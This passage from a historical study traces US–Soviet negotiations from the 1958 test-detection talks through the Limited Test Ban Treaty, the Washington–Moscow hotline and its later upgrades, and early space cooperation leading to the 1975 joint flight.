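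The conference adjourned on 18 December and never reconvened, leaving an interim report to the governments but no joint recommendations. Kuznetsov told reporters that the West had turned it "into a means of preparing a surprise attack", according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Conference at Geneva*. The Soviet government nevertheless wanted to continue. It proposed resuming on 5 January 1959 and then on 15 January, according to its UN ambassador (Sobolev, 1959, *Question of Measures to Prevent Surprise Attack*).

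Foster told Dulles in January that most participants thought it useless to resume on the same narrow basis, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among John Foster Dulles, Department of State Officials*. But he did not think the talks had been wasted. He had come to see Soviet secrecy as a military asset, since hiding a missile base protected it as effectively as burying it in concrete. Coe and Vaynman later described this difficulty. Inspectors could not look for signs of a surprise attack without learning where the missiles were, whereas control posts could monitor earthquakes without revealing those locations.

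The narrow instructions were therefore probably not the only cause of the failure. Christian Herter, Dulles's deputy, had hoped the delegation would come up with specific limits to discuss, but it could not. With freer instructions the Americans might have agreed to the Soviet agenda, but they would have had little to propose under it.

### The moratorium and the new data

On 22 August, the day after the first conference ended, Eisenhower offered to negotiate a test ban treaty based on the experts' report. He also offered to stop American testing for a year from the start of negotiations on 31 October, as long as the Soviet Union did not test. Britain made a similar offer. The Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission had wanted to continue testing until a treaty was in force. The Soviet Union tested again that autumn, but by early November all three powers had stopped.

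The testing moratorium was a political commitment with no agreed verification, and it lasted almost three years. Before the talks opened, Herter said that the American aim was to find out whether the Soviet Union would submit to inspection, because disarmament would be impossible without it. Ending testing was not the aim in itself, and he thought it mattered little either way.

The technical basis for the talks soon weakened. In October 1958, just before the halt began, the United States had set off more underground explosions in the Hardtack II series. They showed that analysts had misjudged the strength of Rainier's signal, so many more earthquakes than expected would resemble an explosion of a given size. Background noise also made the first movement of the ground harder to read. The experts had expected their system to work well at five kilotons. According to the State Department's *Summary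 of Print Volume III*, American officials now believed it would be as reliable only at 20 kilotons and above.

The Americans presented the findings in Geneva in January 1959, and the Soviet delegation refused to reopen the experts' conclusions. Philip Farley, a State Department official, argued that the new data had not destroyed the agreement. The experts had underestimated how many events would remain unexplained, but they had also agreed that inspectors could visit the sites of such events, and that principle still stood. The physicist Wolfgang Panofsky, a member of the American technical delegation later that year, told Congress in 1960 that nobody knew how many small earthquakes the Soviet Union had, and that this uncertainty was considerably larger than the change caused by Hardtack II.

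A second technical meeting in late 1959 made matters worse. At the 1958 conference the American physicist Hans Bethe had presented calculations meant to show that nobody could muffle an underground explosion. He now had to tell the Soviet scientists that he had been wrong and that a test in a large enough cavity would send out a much weaker signal. Bethe favoured a test ban and later said he felt "deeply embarrassed", because the argument implied that the Russians would cheat on a massive scale. The Soviet scientists eventually accepted the theory but said nobody had shown it would work in practice. By September 1965 the United States had still not tested it with a nuclear explosion.

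The two sides also discovered that the English and Russian texts of the 1958 report differed on how the seismographs should respond. Each had read the report as recommending the kind of instrument it already used. The Americans had a seismograph built to the Soviet reading and set it up in Oklahoma beside one of their own. A small earthquake occurred within eight hours, and the Soviet version recorded the first movement less clearly than the American one. The Soviet scientists still maintained that the Hardtack II measurements were irrelevant because the Americans had used the wrong instruments.

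Errors of this kind were harder to correct than those in a scientific paper because the experts had put their estimates into a document agreed between governments. The Soviet government then treated every correction as an attempt to get more inspectors into its territory. Jacobson and Stein note that the figure of 170 to 180 posts remained the fixed basis of the negotiations for three years.

### How many inspections, and who could refuse them

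A treaty with a lower threshold would need more inspections. John McCone, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, said in October 1958 that he understood a five-kiloton limit to require about 100 inspections and a one-kiloton limit about 1,800. Early in the negotiations the Soviet Union demanded a veto over inspections. The United States replied that a veto would make inspections worthless.

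It was also unclear how much inspectors would find. At Rainier, investigators who knew exactly where the bomb had gone off needed more than two months to reach radioactive material. In December 1961 the United States exploded a five-kiloton device in a salt bed in New Mexico and used it to check its own proposals. From the seismic signals alone, American scientists calculated that the explosion was 80 miles underground, when it was actually at 1,200 feet. The real site also lay outside the area that those proposals would have allowed inspectors to enter.

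The two sides came closer in early 1960. The United States suggested banning underground tests only above a seismic magnitude of 4.75, then thought to correspond to about 19 kilotons, while scientists from both countries worked on ways to detect smaller ones. The Soviet Union accepted the limit in March on condition that both sides also temporarily stopped smaller tests. They were still arguing over that halt when Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane on 1 May, and the talks lost momentum.

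The Soviet Union openly resumed testing in September 1961, the kind of ending Scoville had predicted. He had noticed that the Soviet scientists in Geneva pressed for a system sensitive enough to catch one-kiloton tests, which they had no reason to do if their government intended to cheat. He concluded that Moscow would rather break a moratorium openly than risk being caught in a secret test. The open resumption fits his judgement, although it does not rule out small secret tests before then. The United States resumed underground tests that autumn and atmospheric tests in April 1962. From September 1961 to December 1962 the nuclear powers exploded more megatons than in all previous years together.

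### Leaving out underground tests

In 1958 Senator Albert Gore proposed a test ban that exempted underground tests, and in January 1959 McCone proposed one within the administration. That spring, American negotiators had instructions to fall back on an atmospheric ban if the Soviet Union would not accept enough inspections, but the Soviet Union did not take up the offer.

In 1962 an American committee reconsidered the idea. Foster, who by then headed the new Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, told senators that the United States could detect nearly all atmospheric tests from outside the Soviet Union, and underwater tests fairly easily. He said some tests in outer space would be hard to detect, but control posts on Soviet soil would help only modestly. On 27 August the United States and Britain proposed two draft treaties, a ban on all tests that required inspections and a partial ban, without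 inspections, that exempted underground tests. The Soviet Union rejected the partial ban because it allowed underground tests to continue.

Eleven months later the Soviet Union accepted almost the same terms. American, British and Soviet negotiators initialled the Limited Test Ban Treaty in Moscow on 25 July 1963, and their foreign ministers signed it on 5 August. The treaty banned tests far out in space, although these remained difficult to detect, but left out underground tests, which could not be verified without sending people into the other side's territory.

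This also meant that the treaty restricted the armed forces less. Foster's agency saw continued underground testing as an advantage because it would allow the United States to go on improving its weapons and keep its laboratories ready in case the Soviet Union broke the treaty. It is therefore impossible to tell from the record whether the governments accepted the treaty because it needed no inspectors or because it limited their weapons programmes so little. The treaty did end their atmospheric tests, whose radioactive fallout had caused the greatest public concern. But the United States and the Soviet Union continued to test underground for almost three decades, and governments did not complete a treaty banning those tests until 1996.

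### Did the experts or the missile crisis bring about the treaty?

The experts' meeting clearly caused the negotiations. Eisenhower based his offer on their report, and the moratorium began with the talks. Before 1958 the United States had treated a test ban as one part of a larger disarmament package, which was harder to do after the report. The experts also established that tests in the air were much easier to monitor than tests underground, and the treaty separated banned from permitted tests in roughly the same way. But an American panel under Bethe had already concluded in the spring of 1958 that the country's own detection system could pick up large explosions in the atmosphere, so the negotiators could have drawn that line without a conference.

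The conference may have delayed a partial ban. In August 1958 American officials considered halting only atmospheric tests but dropped the idea because they thought the public would not understand it. The experts had just announced that a complete ban was technically feasible, and diplomats spent the next three years arguing mainly about its control system.

The argument that the Cuban missile crisis led to the partial test ban rests on timing. The Soviet Union rejected a partial ban two months before the crisis of October 1962 and accepted one nine months after it. Both leaders had come close to nuclear war, and they agreed on the Washington–Moscow hotline a few weeks before they concluded the treaty. Yet the crisis did not settle the dispute over inspections. In December 1962 Khrushchev offered two or three inspections a year, the United States eventually came down to seven, and neither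 side moved further, even though the technical problem had become easier. American seismologists had cut their estimate of shallow Soviet earthquakes above magnitude 4.75 from about 100 a year to about 40.

Other changes happened in the same months. Fallout reached its highest levels in 1962, and both powers had completed large series of tests. The United States had so many warheads that President Kennedy had cut orders for new ones by several thousand, and his officials had become less interested in further testing. In mid-1962, before the crisis, a non-aligned delegate in Geneva feared that real negotiations would have to wait until the end of 1963, when both sides would have tested and studied the results, but the treaty came a few months before then.

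The Cuban missile crisis probably helps to explain why the Soviet Union accepted in 1963 what it had refused in 1962, although the evidence is mostly the order of events. It does not explain the terms, which the United States and Britain had already proposed. The experts had helped to start the talks in 1958, but the treaty did not use the control system they had designed.

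## The Washington–Moscow hotline and its later additions

The hotline took much less time to negotiate than the test ban treaty. The United States offered it as a separate measure in December 1962, the Soviet Union accepted in April 1963, and the two governments signed a binding memorandum that June. The agreement limited no weapons and required no inspectors. But the idea was several years old by then, and both governments had included it in plans for worldwide disarmament.

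### One item in two disarmament plans

*Nuclear Hotlines* (Miller, 2020) dates the first unsuccessful proposal for a direct line to 1958, the year of the Surprise Attack Conference. In September 1961 President Kennedy presented the UN General Assembly with a programme for "general and complete disarmament", under which states would give up almost all their armed forces in stages. The programme included an international commission to study the risks of war, among them "failure of communication". In April 1962 the United States submitted a draft treaty outline to the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament, a negotiating conference that had opened in Geneva the month before. The outline went further by proposing rapid communications among heads of government and with the UN Secretary-General.

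The first Soviet draft, in March 1962, had no provision for better communications between heads of government. The Soviet Union added one on 16 July, along with advance notice of large troop movements, an exchange of military missions and a ban on joint manoeuvres. From then on the two governments wanted much the same thing, but FAS's *Hot Line Agreements* notes that the Soviet measures could not be separated from the rest of the Soviet plan. This extreme form of linkage meant that the two governments could not set up a telegraph line until they had agreed how to abolish their armies.

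### The missile crisis and a separate offer

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, Kennedy and Khrushchev had to rely on ordinary diplomatic channels. *In Case of Emergency* (Maranzani, 2013) reports that one of Khrushchev's messages took more than 12 hours to receive and translate. Khrushchev broadcast another reply on Radio Moscow because he could not wait for diplomats to deliver it. Kennedy's advisers also had two contradictory letters from Khrushchev and had to guess what Moscow intended. A faster line would have shortened the delays, but Kennedy would still have had to decide which letter to believe.

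Secretary of State Dean Rusk discussed measures against surprise attack with Anastas Mikoyan, a senior Soviet leader, on 30 November, as the U.S. Department of State's *List of Documents* shows. On 12 December the United States submitted a working paper to the Geneva committee on reducing the risk of war through accident, miscalculation or failure of communication. The paper proposed several measures, including a link between capitals, that governments could adopt together or one at a time, so a government could now accept the link alone.

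### Why Moscow accepted the link alone

On 5 April 1963, Semyon Tsarapkin, the diplomat who had sat with the Soviet scientists at the 1958 conference on test detection, told the committee that his government agreed to the link "immediately, without waiting for general and complete disarmament".

Little else in Soviet behaviour pointed to an agreement, and the tone of the talks did not generally improve while the two sides negotiated the link. Clemens and Griffiths (1965), in *The Soviet Position on Arms Control and Disarmament*, a study for the US arms control agency, found no immediate or dramatic shift in Soviet disarmament positions after the missile crisis. In the spring of 1963 the communist delegations in Geneva attacked American bases overseas and Western plans for defence cooperation. On 26 April, the day the American delegate first mentioned that the two sides might agree on the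 link, the Soviet delegate fiercely attacked the Western powers. Three days later a Soviet negotiator called the test ban debate "a sheer waste of time". The day after the two governments signed the hotline memorandum, the Soviet delegation rejected a Mexican draft treaty against stationing nuclear weapons in space.

The acceptance surprised officials in Washington, who attributed it to the missile crisis. Miller takes this account from the memoir of Mason Willrich, who drafted the American delegation's instructions, so it is an American explanation of a Soviet decision. Tsarapkin's statement shows that Moscow had dropped its condition but does not explain why.

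The Soviet amendments of July 1962 show that Moscow was interested in better communications before the crisis. By April 1963, the leaders had been through the crisis and the United States had offered the link as a separate measure. The crisis probably prompted that offer too, so it remains the most likely explanation for the agreement. But the Soviet Union might have accepted a separate offer in the summer of 1962 if the United States had made one.

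### The memorandum and its annex

Charles Stelle, the American representative, and Tsarapkin began direct talks on 9 April, four days after the Soviet acceptance, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *U.S. Cool To U.K. "Hot Line" Interest*. They signed the hotline agreement ten weeks later. The headline indicates that Britain was also interested in the link but got little encouragement from Washington. France got its own line to Moscow in 1966, and Britain got one in 1967.

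The main text of the *Memorandum of Understanding* has three short paragraphs. Each government must arrange for the link on its own territory, keep it working continuously and deliver incoming messages promptly to its head of government. An equally binding annex covers the equipment and costs.

Under the annex, messages travelled by telegraph cable from Washington through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki to Moscow. A radio circuit through Tangier carried technical messages between the operators and served as a backup if the cable failed. Both circuits could carry messages in both directions at the same time. The terminals were teleprinters, which print typed text, so the leaders could not speak to each other. Moscow wrote in Russian and Washington in English, and the receiving side had to translate, so part of the delay that had caused trouble in October remained.

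Each government gave the other, free of charge, four sets of teleprinter equipment in its own language, with tools, manuals and a year's supply of spare parts. The United States also supplied four sets of encoding machines, which the Soviet Union paid for. Each side prepared the key tapes for its own messages and delivered them through the other side's embassy in its own capital.

The United States paid for the cable from Washington to London, the Soviet Union paid for the cable from Helsinki to Moscow, and they split the cost of the section between London and Helsinki equally. Each paid for its own radio transmissions. The annex also adopted existing international standards for telegraph and radio circuits, and let the agencies running the link settle technical questions without a new agreement.

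This amount of detail prevented the kind of misunderstanding that followed the 1958 conference, when the English and Russian texts of the experts' report implied different seismographs. In 1963 each government handed over the actual machines. Disagreements about details can also delay a hotline for years. Miller notes that India and China reportedly agreed to set one up in 2010, but such disagreements still seemed to be preventing it when he wrote a decade later.

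Compliance was easy to check because the operators on either side would notice if the line went dead. Neither government had to admit foreigners to a military site or reveal anything about its forces, so the link avoided the conflict between inspection and secrecy that Coe and Vaynman describe.

The memorandum contains almost no rules on using the link. It is "for use in time of emergency", but neither government has to send a message or answer one. In *Close Calls*, Taylor and Bean (2022) suggest that this was probably a compromise, reflecting a fear that a hotline might weaken nuclear deterrence. The American working paper of December 1962, which predates the negotiations, offers a simpler explanation. It argued that listing every situation in which leaders might use the link was neither necessary nor desirable, and suggested reserving the link for emergencies, such as a military crisis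 moving too fast for normal diplomacy.

### A first step toward the test ban?

In *White House Announcement of Agreement To Link Washington and Moscow*, issued when the hotline agreement was signed, Kennedy (1963) called the link a "limited but practical step" and hoped that "more encompassing measures" would follow. The two governments signed the test ban treaty less than seven weeks later. On 16 August, Stelle told the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament that the treaty had followed the hotline agreement, and described both as initial breakthroughs.

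The order of events gives little evidence that the hotline caused the treaty. More likely, both resulted from the leaders' greater willingness to reduce the risk of war after the missile crisis. American, British and Soviet scientists had met privately in London in March, before Moscow accepted the link, to look for a compromise on testing. Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, wrote to Khrushchev about a test ban in April and May. On 10 June, ten days before the hotline signing, the Western governments announced the high-level talks that would produce the treaty. Moscow's acceptance of the link in April may have encouraged these governments, but they were already pursuing a test ban by then.

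### Messages in two Middle Eastern wars

The link opened on 30 August 1963. Taylor and Bean record that it was first used officially after Kennedy's assassination that November. It was first used in a military conflict during the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967, in which the United States supported Israel and the Soviet Union supported Egypt and Syria. The two governments had not used the line during the weeks of rising tension before the war. Once fighting began, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, sent a message urging President Lyndon Johnson to work with him to end it.

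The two sides exchanged twenty messages. Johnson used the line to assure Kosygin that Washington also wanted a ceasefire and to explain American naval movements in the Mediterranean, which the Soviet Union might otherwise have taken as preparations to join the war. FAS cites this explanation as evidence that the link was useful.

The exchange on 10 June was much less reassuring. Kosygin complained that Johnson's information that Israel was halting its operations in Syria "is not borne out". He threatened military action unless the fighting stopped within hours, and warned of a clash that would lead to "a grave catastrophe". Johnson responded by moving the US Sixth Fleet closer to Syria. The crisis eased, partly because Israel had by then taken the Golan Heights and was ready to stop. Miller concludes that the hotline made the crisis worse at this point. Kosygin could have sent the same threat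 through an ambassador, but it would have taken longer to reach Johnson.

In 1967 the line helped Johnson explain what the fleet was doing and helped Kosygin make a threat quickly. The messages do not show that the line ended the war. American and Soviet leaders used it again during the Arab–Israeli war of October 1973, but FAS does not credit it with any particular result.

By the late 1960s, ordinary diplomatic communications were at least as fast as the hotline. Simon and Simon (2020), in *Trusting through the Moscow-Washington hotline*, therefore argue that its main value was symbolic. On their account, a leader who uses the private line acts as if the other leader can be trusted, and invites the other to do the same for the length of the crisis. They expect this to work when both leaders believe they are in a crisis, the exchange stays private, and they have no personal trust to rely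 on.

The theory explains why leaders kept using a line that was no longer the fastest. It fits the exchange of 10 June less well, since Kosygin plainly did not believe what Johnson told him. Simon and Simon also chose two crises that the superpowers managed successfully, which makes it hard to tell whether the hotline contributed to that success. They acknowledge that choosing only successes is not generally recommended, but defend it as a way to identify possible causes early in a research programme. They had few Soviet sources and often had to judge Soviet behaviour from Western ones.

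Presidents sometimes used the line to press Moscow or advance negotiations, not only for emergencies or reassurance. During the 1971 war between India and Pakistan, President Nixon's national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, helped draft a hotline message meant to "keep up the pressure" on Moscow. President Jimmy Carter used the line in March 1977 to try to advance the SALT II talks, and later described a hotline message about the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan as the toughest of his presidency. Barack Obama reportedly used the line to warn Vladimir Putin about Russian interference in American elections.

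### Additions from 1971 to 1987

The two governments modernised the link several times and added a second channel below the level of the leaders.

| Addition | Agreed | In operation | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite circuits | 30 September 1971 | January 1978 | Two satellite circuits became the main link |
| Facsimile | 17 July 1984 | 1986 | Leaders could send maps, charts and drawings, and send text faster |
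| Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers | 1987 | 1988 | Officials could exchange notifications around the clock |

The 1971 hotline agreement came out of the SALT negotiations on strategic weapons. Accidents had interrupted the original circuits, and officials doubted that the circuits would survive in an emergency. The SALT delegations set up one working group on preventing accidental war and another on improving the hotline. Both groups finished in the summer of 1971, and the governments concluded the two agreements that September without waiting for a settlement on missiles. They signed the first SALT agreements eight months later.

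The United States provided one satellite circuit through the international Intelsat system, and the Soviet Union provided the other through its own Molniya satellites. Each country had several ground terminals, so the link no longer depended on a single terminal. The 1963 memorandum remained in force except where the new agreement changed it. The old circuits kept running until the satellites were ready, which took more than six years. The two sides then closed the radio circuit but kept the telegraph cable as a backup.

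The companion agreement, known as the Accidents Measures Agreement, partly filled the gap left by the 1963 memorandum by setting out some of the occasions for using the hotline. These included accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incidents involving nuclear weapons, and activities such as missile launches that the other side might misread. Both governments had proposed advance notice of military movements in their disarmament plans of 1961 and 1962. The agreement made a narrower form of notification binding, without adopting the rest of either plan.

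The facsimile agreement began with a study that Congress had required on ways to reduce the risk of nuclear war. President Ronald Reagan proposed the upgrade in May 1983. Negotiators met in Moscow that August and held three more rounds in 1984, alternating between the capitals, before signing in July. Détente had been over for more than three years, and the first round of talks on intermediate-range missiles had ended in 1983 without agreement, but the two governments could still improve a channel that both already used. In 2007 they set up a computer network for the hotline, which has carried email since January 2008.

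The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers were a larger change. In 1985 William Ury, an American negotiation specialist, proposed a joint centre for controlling crises, and other experts had similar ideas. The governments instead set up a centre in each capital, the American one in the State Department and the Russian one in the Ministry of Defence. Their staffs communicate routinely, so officials can clear up a problem without involving a president.

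According to the Arms Control Association, the centers came to carry the notifications that arms control treaties require, while the hotline remained reserved for heads of government. The centers exchange information regularly, whereas the hotline may go unused for months. Much of that regular exchange exists because the two governments had already made commitments that required it, as India and Pakistan had before they began exchanging lists of nuclear sites.

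### The case against hotlines

Leaders can use a hotline to threaten or deceive, or decline to use it. Miller cites a study by Simon and Simon, who interpret Moscow's silence before the 1967 war as a sign that it was not interested in calming the crisis. Taylor and Bean report that American diplomats worry that Chinese officials disdain hotlines because they prefer to keep opponents uncertain.

The hotline's speed can also do harm. Leaders may answer before thinking, or resolve an ambiguity that would have let one of them back down without embarrassment. They may also act without information that arrives more slowly. During the 1967 war, the leaders failed to take account of an important meeting between diplomats because the hotline exchange had moved ahead of it.

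Another objection is that the hotline might fail in a nuclear war. The economist Thomas Schelling, an early advocate of the hotline, argued that leaders would need to communicate to keep such a war limited or to stop it. In 1983 a group at Harvard University warned that the link might not survive any but the smallest nuclear exchange. The strategist Desmond Ball reached a similar conclusion in 1991, after the hotline had moved to satellites. Ball still wanted a better hotline, because improving it would cost little compared with what it might save.

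Miller accepts most of these criticisms but replies that a hotline is an insurance policy. It may not help in a particular crisis, but it costs little, and leaders who need it will have no time to build one. The low cost is a good reason to have a hotline. But the comparison is too generous in one respect, because an insurer has to pay a valid claim, while the 1963 memorandum obliges neither government to answer a message. The hotline's value in a crisis depends on whether both leaders want to use it to avoid war, which the agreement could not guarantee.

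Schelling had also hoped that the hotline would lead to many more preparations for calming crises. In 1984 he wrote that it had not been the last step, but "certainly did not initiate a proliferation of preparatory measures". Miller calls the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers and the Incidents at Sea Agreement extensions of the same idea. The incidents agreement was already twelve years old in 1984, so it had evidently not satisfied Schelling. The centers opened in 1988 and were closer to what he wanted, although much of their work came from arms control treaties the two governments negotiated separately.

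## Space cooperation, from the 1962 data exchange to the 1975 joint flight

In October 1964, just over a year after the hotline opened, another link between Washington and Moscow, which officials called the "cold line", began carrying weather data. It was part of a space information exchange agreed in 1962, and like most of that exchange it performed poorly. Nothing larger followed until 1970, when the two countries began talks on docking their spacecraft. They signed a binding agreement in 1972 and carried out a joint flight in 1975. Their diplomats had meanwhile negotiated a treaty banning nuclear weapons in orbit, without waiting for scientific cooperation to progress.

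### Letters after Glenn's flight

Before 1962 the Soviet Union rejected or ignored nearly every American offer to cooperate in space. In January 1961 President Kennedy invited the Soviets to join work on weather forecasting, communications satellites and probes to Mars and Venus. A US government panel drew up detailed proposals, but the Soviets showed no interest. Soviet officials maintained that the two countries had to settle disarmament first, according to *History of U.S.-Soviet Cooperation in Space*, a 1985 study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment.

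On 20 February 1962 John Glenn became the first American to orbit the Earth. The next day, in *Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy*, Khrushchev (1962) congratulated the president and suggested that the two countries pool their efforts. Kennedy accepted at once and sent specific proposals on 7 March. Khrushchev replied on 20 March with a similar list, adding the rescue of spacecraft and space law. He still wrote that the scale of cooperation depended on disarmament, but he no longer made disarmament a condition for starting. The hotline, by contrast, remained tied to the Soviet disarmament plan for another year.

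Kennedy thought Glenn's flight had helped by giving the United States "more chips on the table". The congressional study traces the Soviet change to late 1961, when the Berlin crisis and the break with China led Moscow to reconsider its whole approach to the United States. Glenn's flight may therefore have given Moscow an occasion to cooperate more than a reason to.

NASA, the American space agency, had drafted most of Kennedy's list. *The Partnership*, NASA's official history of the 1975 flight, describes a deliberate strategy in which technical officials would negotiate, and the two countries would run their own projects and exchange the results. Neither would have to build its experiments into the other's spacecraft. Eugene Skolnikoff, a former White House science aide, later complained that this ruled out any joint research and development. Arnold Frutkin, who ran NASA's international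 programmes, accepted the description but thought NASA should pursue what was possible, however undramatic.

### Three separate projects

Hugh Dryden, NASA's deputy administrator, met Anatoly Blagonravov of the Soviet Academy of Sciences in New York on 27 March, a week after Khrushchev's reply. Blagonravov had few instructions. He raised American nuclear tests and spy satellites, and Dryden answered that he had authority only over technical matters. Blagonravov also said he would rather conclude an agreement on each project as it became ready than negotiate everything at once. Dryden noted with relief that this seemed to rule out a pledge on spy satellites as a precondition.

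Dryden was less sure of his own government, and in May he asked the State Department whether Kennedy wanted real cooperation or propaganda. An official assured him that the president would go as far as the Soviets would. Dryden and Blagonravov met again in Geneva at the end of the month, and on 8 June they agreed on three projects.

- Weather satellites: Each country would photograph clouds from its own satellites and send the other the pictures and its analysis over a permanent cable link. Later they would coordinate their launches so that the satellites covered the Earth better.
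- The Earth's magnetic field: Each would launch one satellite with measuring instruments, and they would exchange the results along with data from surveys on the ground.
- Echo II: NASA planned to launch a large metal-coated balloon that reflected radio signals. Soviet stations would observe it and receive signals bounced off it from the Jodrell Bank radio telescope in England.

None of these projects required either country to show the other a rocket. The weather and magnetic projects needed only data from orbit. For Echo II, the Soviet Union did not have to launch anything, and the United States had to disclose only the launch time and the orbit. Kennedy had also proposed that each country install a tracking station, run by its own technicians, on the other's territory, but the idea was dropped during the talks. Dryden later described the Echo work as "a coordinated rather than joint effort",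 which fits all three projects.

The two men agreed on the text subject to approval by their governments, which had two months to propose changes. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* records that American officials submitted it to the Defense Department, the CIA and the Air Force during that time. Neither side asked for changes. The head of the Soviet Academy, Mstislav Keldysh, confirmed the agreement by letter on 18 October 1962, four days before Kennedy announced that there were Soviet missiles in Cuba. NASA's administrator, James Webb, sent his confirmation by registered mail on 30 October. The White House forbade publicity until the crisis was over, so the two sides did not announce the agreement until 5 December.

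The two sides needed two more meetings in 1963 to work out the details. At the second, in May, Blagonravov said he had tried and failed to get the Academy's approval for all three projects in time, according to the Office of the Historian's *Telegram From the Mission in Geneva to the Department of State*. The Academy wanted him to report in person first. The resulting memorandum took effect on 1 August 1963, more than 17 months after Khrushchev's first letter.

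### Late replies and poor data

Two weeks later Dryden sent Blagonravov a list of the steps needed to meet their deadlines. Blagonravov did not reply until December. In January 1964 Webb told President Johnson that the Academy had missed the deadlines for most of its tasks. His report is among the documents in NASA's *The Development of International Space Cooperation*.

The Echo II experiment went best. NASA launched the satellite on 25 January 1964, and Soviet observatories watched it inflate to a diameter of 41 metres, photographed it and sent the Americans their data. In February and March, Jodrell Bank and an observatory near Gorky carried out 34 communications exercises. But the Soviet side would only receive signals, not transmit them, and it used frequencies that interested NASA less. It supplied no radar data, although it had never promised to. Dryden told senators a year later that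 he did not want to overstate the technical benefits, but that the experiment had been a useful exercise in organising something with the Soviet Union.

The other projects produced less. Soviet weather data arrived late and were worse than the Americans had expected. The two countries exchanged magnetic measurements from the ground but none from satellites. In 1964 Dryden and Blagonravov agreed to publish a joint work on space biology and medicine. It did not begin to appear until 1975, largely because Soviet replies took up to two years.

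Secrecy was one cause of the failures. Data are of little use to scientists who do not know how the instruments worked, and in a separate exchange in June 1963 Soviet scientists had refused to give the Americans those details for a Mars probe. Military secrecy could therefore obstruct even an exchange that did not involve showing rockets. The congressional study also attributes the failures to inadequate Soviet equipment for processing data. Webb pointed out that the Academy's negotiators did not run the Soviet space programme and often seemed poorly informed about its hardware. Some of the failures probably occurred because people promised what they had no power to deliver, so those failures were weak evidence of bad faith.

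### A plan to raise the stakes step by step

In September 1963 Kennedy proposed a joint expedition to the Moon in a speech to the UN General Assembly. Webb's report, which Kennedy had requested before his death, described how the two countries might work towards this in stages. They would first complete the tasks already agreed, then exchange data from their past crewed flights, then outline their Moon programmes, and only then compare detailed plans and look for joint projects.

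This resembles the gradual approach that Watson later modelled, but the United States could also check some of the early Soviet data against its own sources, so it might notice false information while little was at stake. Serious security questions would arise only at the last step. Webb also set limits that made a joint landing unlikely. He held that the United States should not depend on Soviet performance for anything that affected its own ability to operate in space, and that it needed its own large rocket in any case.

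He considered about 15 specific projects and found drawbacks in nearly all of them. One project was a common docking system that would let each country rescue the other's astronauts. He concluded that it wouldn't appeal to either side, because it would expose guidance systems, docking hardware and flying techniques.

The plan never got far enough to be tested. In 1964 the Soviet Union decided to pursue its own Moon landing, and Webb's main concern was to get there first. Dryden described the existing arrangement to Congress in 1965 as "limited coordination of programs and exchange of information rather than true cooperation". Better cloud pictures would probably not have led to a joint expedition, since both governments wanted to win the race to the Moon.

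### From docking talks to a binding agreement

NASA won the race to the Moon in July 1969. Thomas Paine, Webb's successor, had already begun writing to Keldysh about cooperation. In 1970 the Soviet side agreed to discuss compatible docking systems, an idea Webb had thought neither side would want.

The congressional study offers several explanations without settling on one. Soviet crews had failed to dock in 1968 and apparently again in 1969, so Soviet engineers had a technical reason to be interested. Relations were improving, and a joint flight would help Soviet prestige. A Soviet account from 1976 attributes the change almost entirely to better relations. The end of the race probably mattered too, because neither country could now lose it by showing the other how its spacecraft docked.

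Five Americans visited Moscow from 26 to 28 October 1970, the first delegation of NASA engineers and officials to do so. Frutkin, who had attended the talks with Blagonravov, said the meeting "was clearly different from anything we had ever had before with them", according to NASA's history. In the 1960s the Americans had met senior academicians, but this time they met the deputy director of the Soviet crewed programme and the engineer responsible for the docking assembly. The two delegations divided the work among three groups in only three days.

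In January 1971 NASA and the Academy also signed a wider agreement, which set up five other working groups on subjects from weather satellites to space medicine. They agreed to exchange lunar soil samples. Soviet officials preferred a general text, but the Americans insisted on specific goals because of their experience in the 1960s. This insistence was the clearest effect of the first exchange on the second. NASA had learned to specify who would do what, although it had gained little reason to trust its partner.

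George Low, NASA's deputy administrator, proposed a joint test flight on the same visit. The Soviet side accepted in June but wanted to use its Salyut space station instead of a Soyuz spacecraft. By December both sides thought the mission was feasible, and the White House asked NASA for a firm recommendation before President Nixon's summit with Brezhnev.

Low flew to Moscow secretly in April 1972, telling colleagues that he was on leave for family business. On the day he left, the *New York Times* ran a front-page interview in which a Soviet academician announced the meetings. Low trusted the engineering by then, but he wanted to be sure that both sides meant the same thing by a schedule and a chain of command. His hosts began by telling him that they would use a Soyuz instead of a Salyut, because Salyut had only one docking port and adding a second would cost too much. Low accepted this,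 since the Americans had originally suggested Soyuz. He then complained that the Soviets had never answered a request for regular telephone calls between the two project managers, and they settled the matter immediately.

The hardest moment came when the Soviet side returned an American draft with changes. Low thought the new version recorded mutual understanding but no agreement, and he warned that he would advise against the flight unless the two sides put firm commitments in writing. Over lunch at the embassy, he and two colleagues rewrote the text, including 12 principles for running the mission. The Soviet delegation accepted it that afternoon with small edits.

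Nixon and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, signed the intergovernmental space agreement in Moscow on 24 May 1972, during the summit at which the two navies' representatives also signed the incidents at sea agreement. It entered into force on signature, committed both countries to a joint flight in 1975, and cited the document Low had signed in April. Diplomats had left the agreement's wording to the last few days, and Low approved the final text by telephone from a San Diego hotel at six in the morning Moscow time on the day of the signing. The binding agreement came 19 months after the engineers' first meeting.

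### What the engineers had to show each other

At the first meeting in 1970 the Americans visited Star City, the cosmonauts' training centre, and sat in the simulators. Glynn Lunney, a NASA flight director, sketched the control panels from memory and was struck by how simple they were. The Soviet engineers handed over papers on their docking assembly, radio guidance and rendezvous method, in which radar could bring two spacecraft together automatically from tens of kilometres away. The Americans described how their craft docked and presented their planned space station, Skylab, but the Soviets did not mention future programmes in their presentations.

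The working groups later exchanged models for calculating orbits and information on the spacecraft's surface materials, lights and control systems, and they jointly chose the seals for the docking system. Each country had to train the other's crew on its own equipment. Progress could be slow. According to NASA's history, one American chairman noted that "translations cannot be trusted" and that everything took about twice as long to say in Russian.

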